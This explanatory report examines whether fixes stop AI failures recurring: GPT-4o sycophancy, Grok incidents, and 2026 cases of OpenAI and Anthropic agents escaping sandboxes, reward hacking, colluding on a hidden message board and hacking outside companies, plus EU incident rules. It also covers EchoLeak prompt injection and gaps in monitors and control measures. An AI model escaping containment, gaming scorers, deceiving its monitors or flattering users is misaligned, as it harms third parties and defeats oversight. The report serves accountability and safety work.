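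OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher. Developers had applied this reward only when training the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reused the model's answers as examples in later training.

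In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality, so Codex needed the line in its prompt. OpenAI's evidence that the reward caused the problem is good but not conclusive. The surest test would be to train the same model with and without the reward, which OpenAI doesn't report doing.

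A fix can carry over to later models if the developer builds it into their training. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in its tests, and that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company thinks the models picked up the behaviour mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. It had more success training on principles than on the test. Documents about the values it wants Claude to have, and stories about AIs that behave admirably, also improved behaviour in situations unlike those in the training material.

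A perfect score on the blackmail test is weak evidence by itself, since Anthropic had already shown that direct training could raise the score without improving the model's behavior elsewhere. The continued improvement Anthropic reports on its wider automated assessment is more reassuring, but both tests are the company's own.

### Can anyone find the root cause in a trained model?

Engineers could find the rule in the infusion pump's software that applied one volume setting to every alarm. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and nobody can yet reliably identify the cause of a failure by examining them.

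Developers can look for causes in the data, rewards, prompt and other things they control. They can give the same model the same input thousands of times, or remove one suspected instruction and see whether the failure stops, whereas a hospital can't repeat an operation to see whether the surgeon would leave a sponge behind again. These tests may show which change made the failure more likely without explaining what happened inside the model, and that is often enough to prevent a recurrence.

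Ezell and colleagues list three things for investigators of AI agents to examine. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The researchers use this last term to describe an agent's behavior and don't claim that it thinks like a person.

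Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to catch the instructions or block the leak, and the contextual factor was the email. But they couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's or had identified them and complied anyway. They also couldn't judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

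To answer such questions, investigators need three kinds of record:

- **Activity logs:** every prompt, piece of outside information, written reasoning step, answer and action, with times and version numbers.
- **System documentation and access:** how developers trained and tested the model, what they changed in each version, and the settings and access needed to replay the incident.
- **Tool information:** which tools the agent could use, what permissions it had, what it did with them and what errors occurred.

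These records often don't exist by the time someone wants them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, so the logs of a failure discovered after six weeks might be gone. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. A model's written reasoning can also mislead investigators, because it doesn't always match what led the model to its answer.

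None of the framework's three groups has an obvious place for a manager's decision to launch a model despite a warning. Aviation's methods do cover such decisions, which matter if the aim is to change the process.

Sidhu and colleagues find gaps at every stage from noticing a failure to learning from it. The AI industry has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Nobody has settled whether incident reports should contain enough information to find the cause or only flag cases for investigation. The paper compared the published safety policies of eleven companies, and about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. OpenAI cited a plan but gave no operational details. The companies may do more than they publish.

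Reporting rules also have to serve two purposes, learning from failures and holding companies accountable. These conflict because a company that expects a fine will volunteer less information, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and finds that few reporting systems are designed to do both. It suggests that AI may need a separate system for each.

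### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

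OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the flattery. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the company thinks the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total and the ratings for 10%, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.94 to 0.81. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.85 to 0.70. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although the developers never asked for it and the main reward is still higher for the honest answer.

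The release process had failed as well. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company launched the update anyway. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

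OpenAI promised to change the process by adding tests for sycophancy, treating behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and giving more weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good. It had also promised in its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training techniques. It did not say it would stop using the thumbs-up reward, which it still described as often useful.

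Whether the problem returned depends on what counts as the same problem. Restoring the old version reduced ChatGPT's flattery but didn't end it. By OpenAI's own measure, sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them later fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5, which launched in August 2025. After GPT-5.1 launched that November, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Overfamiliarity isn't the same as encouraging someone's bad decision, but both could come from rewarding answers that people like. OpenAI's later investigation explains the goblins but not the overfamiliarity, so nobody outside the company can say whether the old cause was back.

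### Four failures at Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on his social network, X. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee for making the change without approval. The company removed the instruction.

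Three months later, Grok started bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, a case Ezell and colleagues use to illustrate how a system prompt can cause an incident. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and bypassed its review process. The answers had nothing to do with those in February, but on xAI's account the cause was much the same, because removing the line in February had left one person still able to change the prompt without effective review.

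This time xAI announced process changes. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, a software update had reactivated old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The update, which was active for 16 hours, also made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts by users on X. xAI apologised, deleted the old instructions, restructured the software and published the new prompt.

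xAI's May measures were a poor match for the July failure. The company didn't describe the July update as unauthorised, so requiring approval for each change would have helped only if reviewers had tested what Grok would say after the update. Round-the-clock monitoring should have helped, but the failure still continued in public for 16 hours. The published prompts did let outsiders see some of Grok's instructions, which made it easier to check the company's account.

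The next failure came from what xAI had allowed the image tool to do, rather than from a stray instruction distorting Grok's answers. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis, and it often complied. Controls on who could edit the prompt did not protect against this. Testing the image tool with hostile requests before its release might have prevented it.

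In January 2026, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but didn't stop the misuse. A few days later, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after that still got some sexualised images, even when they told it that the people pictured had not consented.

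Regulators did little in public about the first two failures. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and a Polish minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. The image scandal brought a much stronger response. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. The European Commission then opened its own investigation. X tightened its rules within days of the first blocks, and Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after X gave them assurances. The threat of losing users and facing fines probably sped up the change, but public anger was growing at the same time, and the two effects can't be separated.

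Both OpenAI and xAI changed their processes, but problems still occurred. xAI's changes after May guarded against the way the previous failure had happened, and the next one happened differently. OpenAI's new checks covered behaviour more broadly, but a harmless verbal habit still spread through several releases.

### Ten failures and an automated researcher

If fixing the cause takes too long, AI systems might do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. For up to 48 hours, they read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tested each method by training a small model for about 30 minutes and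 scoring it.

The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

If a model is honest in 60% of test cases before training and 94% afterwards, the method has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so the agents had to improve on all of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on the third scores 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. If it makes no progress on one of the tests, it scores zero overall.

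Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, too. But when the agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, which is direct evidence that a fix aimed at a narrow set of cases tends not to work beyond them.

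The best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human safety researchers, but the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

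In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had the full training, closed 72%. These figures cover only the ten failures in the study, so they don't show that the smaller training set could replace the rest of the safety training.

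Chen and colleagues did not test whether the failures return. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but they trained each larger model with those methods. That suggests a developer could apply the same remedy to its next model. It doesn't show that a treated model stays fixed, and they acknowledge that they didn't check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers routinely do such training, and it could bring a failure back if the new tasks reward it. A developer could test for this by fixing the model, training it further on ordinary work such as programming, and then repeating the original tests along with some new ones.

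The agents also need a test to work toward before they can start. OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 did not include a test for flattery, and the company found the goblins because users and employees noticed them.

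## Did fixes and process changes stop AI agents from leaving their test environments in 2026?

On 6 July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a service that its AI agents had been using to get out of their sandboxes. Agents got out again within two days, and by 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced much broader changes in August. Another agent got out in September, although this time the company's monitors noticed within 15 minutes. The July patch and the August process changes both targeted the same type of failure, in which an agent reaches a network or computer that its developer meant to block.

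### Warnings in May, June and July

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, many of the company's sandboxes had no internet access, so agents got the software they needed for their work through a shared service. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on that service. The first notes came from agents that couldn't get the files they needed to finish their tasks. One agent asked any other agent that had the missing file to upload it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned.

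By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both episodes as missed warnings. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that such signals could have triggered an earlier response. In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they should have triggered one.

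Heavy use by the agents crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. They took it offline, removed a login that many agents shared, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

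The agents had a new message board later that day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were responsible, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. It linked the attack to the agents on 20 July, after an alert that agents had separately attacked OpenAI's own systems.

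### What the July fixes left in place

The July patch seems to have blocked the route it targeted. About twelve hours after the rebuilt service came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. But the same type of failure recurred when agents found other ways out.

The July fixes addressed only the flaws in the service, but OpenAI later named other causes, including training that had rewarded cheating. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent obtained and copied the original, and received a high score. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. That model had also been in training while the message board and the forbidden internet access existed. Rebuilding the service cleared the old messages but didn't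 change what the model had learned, and agents based on it resumed running on 7 July.

The tests themselves were another cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some difference is expected, since an agent that solves its task quickly doesn't need help. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. The July fixes did not change the tasks.

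The third cause was unclear escalation. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders had described it in June. They treated the outage as a security breach in one service and repaired that service. The hospital that put the wrong lens into two patients also left a cause in place, but investigators there had identified it.

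OpenAI asked two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. The two organisations found that agents could already produce the answer to any task before they attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents' written reasoning showed that most joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. OpenAI said this effort to look legitimate was pointless because its version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer.

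### The August plan

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and moved staff to security and safety work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: the attack, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. State attorneys general had also written to the company by then. It is therefore hard to say how much of the plan was a response to the failure alone.

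The technical report describes the plan in detail. The table sorts the plan's main items, along with emergency measures from July, by type and by OpenAI's progress on each when it published the report.

| Change | Type | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Block ExploitGym and remove the shared service from the sandboxes | Patch | Done |
| Shut down the model behind most of the attack and lock it away | Patch | Done |
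| Run high-risk code in stronger sandboxes behind two separate network barriers | Process change | Required, with some parts unfinished |
| Monitor agents' written reasoning whenever the most capable models train or take tests with tools | Process change | Required, with the rollout continuing |
| Page staff about severe alerts and expect them to pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | Process change | In force |
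| Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Process change | Under way |
| Teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents | Process change | Under way |
| Use AI agents to attack the company's own sandboxes continuously | Process change | First tests under way |
| Stop a test automatically if nobody answers an alert | Process change | Planned |
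| Define which warnings staff must escalate and who can stop or restart a run | Process change | Planned |

OpenAI listed many of these items under "Changes made", although it described several as ongoing or planned. The escalation rules, which addressed the failures of late May and 27 June most directly, were among the least finished.

The plan covered all three causes that the July fixes had not addressed, and much of it didn't depend on the next escape resembling the last one. For example, two separate network barriers should contain an agent that gets past one of them, even by an unknown method. OpenAI also claimed that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. That is plausible, but it probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what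 it learned from the same incident.

### An alert in 15 minutes, a stop in two and a half hours

The first reported test of the plan came 25 days after OpenAI published it. On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches returned nothing useful, it began testing its network restrictions. It found a gap and contacted a public chatbot, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

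The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop that should then have ended the run failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

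OpenAI had based its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to carry out, on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false, and although the second was true, detecting an escape doesn't end it.

The times from July and September suggest that the plan sped up detection far more than response. In July, eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that exposed them, and responders then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In September, detection was about a thousand times faster, while the response was only about twice as fast. These are single events, and a lone agent sending questions to a chatbot may be easier to spot than hundreds of agents hiding their work. Still, the difference in detection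 time is large enough to be good evidence that the new monitoring helped.

The delay probably mattered less than it sounds. In July, agents needed about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers, so stopping them after two and a half hours would have prevented that attack. But more capable agents might need less time.

*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September escape, even though the model's reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. The agent had tried to get out despite the penalty. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning changes behaviour gradually, so a correct penalty can take many attempts to remove a habit. Developers that fix their rewards therefore still need a secure sandbox while the training takes effect.

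OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocks at two layers of its network defences and limited web requests to approved sites. The blocks and the limit closely resemble items in the August plan, so either OpenAI hadn't finished those items by 20 September or they didn't fully cover this type of training.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes that the August measures were insufficient. They did not keep every agent inside, but they appear to have limited what one agent could do once it was out. A second failure may also have occurred that weekend. Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about this. If Transluce is right, the monitoring looks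 less effective, unless OpenAI knew about the attempt and hadn't disclosed it.

### What OpenAI found when it attacked its own sandboxes

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its strengthened environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. Some of these weaknesses let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

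The results reflected poorly on the August plan, since routes to the internet still existed a month after OpenAI published it. But they supported this kind of testing, which the plan had listed as under way. The July patch closed one known route, whereas the October fixes closed several that no agent was known to have used. OpenAI also reported that the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, which does not mean that no route was left.

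In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI described its new approach as building "an offline world" for its agents. Under the ranking hospitals use for corrective actions, removing the internet connection would count as stronger than monitoring it.

On 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used to automatically check work tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results, Financiarul (2026) reported. This was closer to reward hacking than to an escape, but it is troubling for a plan that depends on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. After this and other incidents, OpenAI said that it had prevented models from reaching the internet during training and evaluation, and that its monitoring now covered all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

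The 6 October incident was the latest on OpenAI's public list when Financiarul reported on it. The absence of later escapes would be weak evidence that the new measures work, because OpenAI has often taken months to find its failures.

### Old failures that came to light later

OpenAI disclosed many more incidents after August than before, but most of them were old, so the increase does not necessarily mean that its agents were getting out more often. Financiarul counted 19 incidents on the company's list, most of them from May or June. Kahn notes that until the September escape, OpenAI had reported no unauthorised activity after 20 July.

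OpenAI found them because it was searching its records more widely. Four of the incidents it published in October had happened in June, and it had discovered three of those only in August or September. In one, an agent that was supposed to look for public information got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. In another, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without the owner's permission. These cases can't be used to judge whether the August plan worked, because they happened before it, but they show that the failure was already much more common in the spring than anyone had realised. The July patch had therefore addressed one instance of a widespread problem.

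Sources give different totals. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, refers to at least 80 incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Some organisations waited a long time to hear. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, a government agency, that agents had broken into the agency's Medicare statistics website, Tom's Hardware reports.

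Outsiders also found failures that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by agents on an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Counting incidents by the date they happened, rather than the date they were disclosed, makes the August plan look better, with dozens of incidents before it and only a few known ones after. But this comparison is flawed too, because OpenAI's agents had fewer chances to escape after July. The company twice paused training and kept its largest planned run on hold for a time. Investigators have also had longer to search the records from spring. If failures take two or three months to surface, as several of the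 June ones did, an October escape might not become public until December or January.

*Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a process that OpenAI introduced on 16 September to shorten these delays. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Straightforward cases should become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, follow a slower track. According to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. A rule like this might have helped the team that saw the message board in May, although it governs what OpenAI publishes and doesn't require anyone to stop a test.

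Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the law should cover such events. His objection is hard to dismiss because companies decide what to report and look worse when they report more.

### The incident that Anthropic's review missed

Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. Google confirmed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies, and Meta disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's case is the most useful comparison because the company searched its past tests systematically.

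Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had hacked real companies. That is about one in 47,000 runs. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need about 141,000 further runs without an incident to be confident that the rate had fallen.

The review also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The incident had gone unnoticed since January, and it came to light because an outside organisation was going to look at the records.

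The January incident closely matches one of the causes OpenAI named. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a hacking test when it accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but an error in the test setup stopped the command from working. It then left the test environment, gained administrator access to an outside computer and continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. OpenAI plans to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Claude had already tried to stop, so this training will help only if the test environment also lets the agent stop.

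Anthropic considers the first three incidents closer to operational failures than model failures. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. If a model believes everything it can reach is part of the test, it has some excuse for attacking outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute suspected a related cause in its own tests of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use their open internet access.

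If the cause is operational, the obvious corrective action is to check before every test that the network settings match the instructions, but that wouldn't be enough by itself. Anthropic also called the four incidents serious and acknowledged that Claude's reasoning had been biased while it took harmful actions against real systems. But it concluded that this was not a new kind of misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers didn't intend.

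Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some work and changed its processes. It said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to ITPro, it later resumed testing under new security rules and changed its training.

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, gives some evidence on whether training can help. It tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than earlier Claude models. Attempts are better evidence than break-ins because they are common enough to measure, but the figure comes from Anthropic's own tests. In two other evaluations, which Anthropic ran without safeguards and designed so that the model couldn't succeed without escaping, Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox or tamper with it in 1.5% of runs, or 1,500 attempts per 100,000 such runs. Training can make attempts rarer,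 but the sandbox still has to stop the rest.

### What outsiders could check

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's fixes comes from OpenAI. The main exception is an investigation by METR and Redwood, who studied about 1,300 transcripts, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of those agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed warnings of May and June and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigation therefore can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of why its staff didn't act sooner.

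The two organisations also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system in 2026. In October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. This is serious because monitoring was the safeguard that worked in September. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

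In November, OpenAI announced that METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire would get access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. This is still much more access than before, but Facebook's privacy assessments showed that an assessor who relies on what the company chooses to disclose can miss a serious failure.

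Experts disagree about what the incidents mean for prevention. Fried and Sabin report that many security specialists think basic controls could have prevented many of them. The July escape supports this view, since OpenAI had given many agents the same login and wasn't monitoring their reasoning during the tests. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, attributes the incidents partly to inadequate controls and partly to models improving faster than the company expected. The flaws that OpenAI's agents found in September support his second point, because some were previously unknown flaws in outside software.

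AI researcher Yoshua Bengio emphasises training instead. He argues that if a scorer fails to detect cheating, training will reward the cheating and make it more likely next time. OpenAI described the same mechanism in its own analysis. Others doubt that developers can ever prevent all such behaviour, because they would have to anticipate every way a model might go wrong. OpenAI told Axios that it didn't expect its latest pause to be its last.

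If some escapes are unavoidable, a developer's ability to stop a run quickly matters as much as the strength of its sandbox, and is much easier to test. OpenAI could stage a harmless escape every week, without warning the staff on duty, and measure the time from the alert to the end of the run. An outside organisation could do the same and publish the results. A few such drills before an agent got out on 20 September might have revealed that the automatic stop didn't work.

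## What do AI laws and regulators now require after a failure?

OpenAI designed its own remedies after the July attack on Hugging Face and decided how much of that work outsiders could check. New laws will take some of those decisions away from AI developers. The EU tells companies how to investigate and correct a failure, and can fine them if they don't. American states mostly require developers to report the worst failures and to keep the safety promises they have published.

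### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rank emergency calls or form part of a medical device. In the amended text published by the European Commission, *Article 17* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to run a quality management system. The provider must have written procedures for design, testing, data, later changes, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and must state which managers and staff are responsible for each. Small companies can use simpler procedures but must still meet the Act's standard of protection.

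Under *Article 20*, a provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has sold if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

*Article 73* covers serious incidents. If a system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue and the caller dies, the provider must report the death as soon as it suspects that the system contributed, and no later than ten days after learning of it. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from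 the report to take its own measures.

To protect evidence, the same article says that a provider investigating a failure must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Investigators need this rule more for AI than for equipment such as a faulty infusion pump, which a hospital can lock away, because a developer can overwrite a faulty model in minutes. The rule shouldn't delay urgent repairs much, because the provider doesn't need the authorities' permission.

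The maker of the hospital system that recommended ten times the right dose would probably report under the EU's medical device rules instead. If the system counts as a medical device, Article 73 requires its maker to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the medical device rules already require reports of injuries.

The three articles cover most of the corrective-action cycle, but none explicitly requires a later check that the correction worked, a step hospitals often skip. Monitoring after sale should reveal some repeat failures, but a provider could report a superficial patch as its corrective action, and the authority would have to notice that the cause remained.

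Technical standards can fill in such details. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, and certification is voluntary. Its clause on corrective action follows the one in ISO 9001, so a certified company must look for the cause of a failure and check whether its remedy worked. The European standard EN 18286 is tied more closely to the law and supports compliance with Article 17. It came out in July 2026, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the draft turned the article into controls that companies can implement and auditors can check. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company that follows it meets the requirements it covers, a presumption that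 an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide.

Few of these duties bind anyone yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring and emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. There will probably be no useful evidence before 2029 on whether these duties prevent repeated failures.

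### A root cause analysis for chatbots and agents

A separate part of the Act covers the models behind chatbots and agents, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce the largest risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this.

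The code, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring root cause analysis for these models. A signatory's incident report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company should also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses.

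The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Repeated reports are useful because investigators rarely know the cause in the first week.

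But the code points investigators mainly toward the model and its safeguards. A developer could describe the outputs, the inputs and the failed sandbox in detail without mentioning that its staff had seen a warning two months earlier. Missed warnings of that kind were part of the cause at OpenAI.

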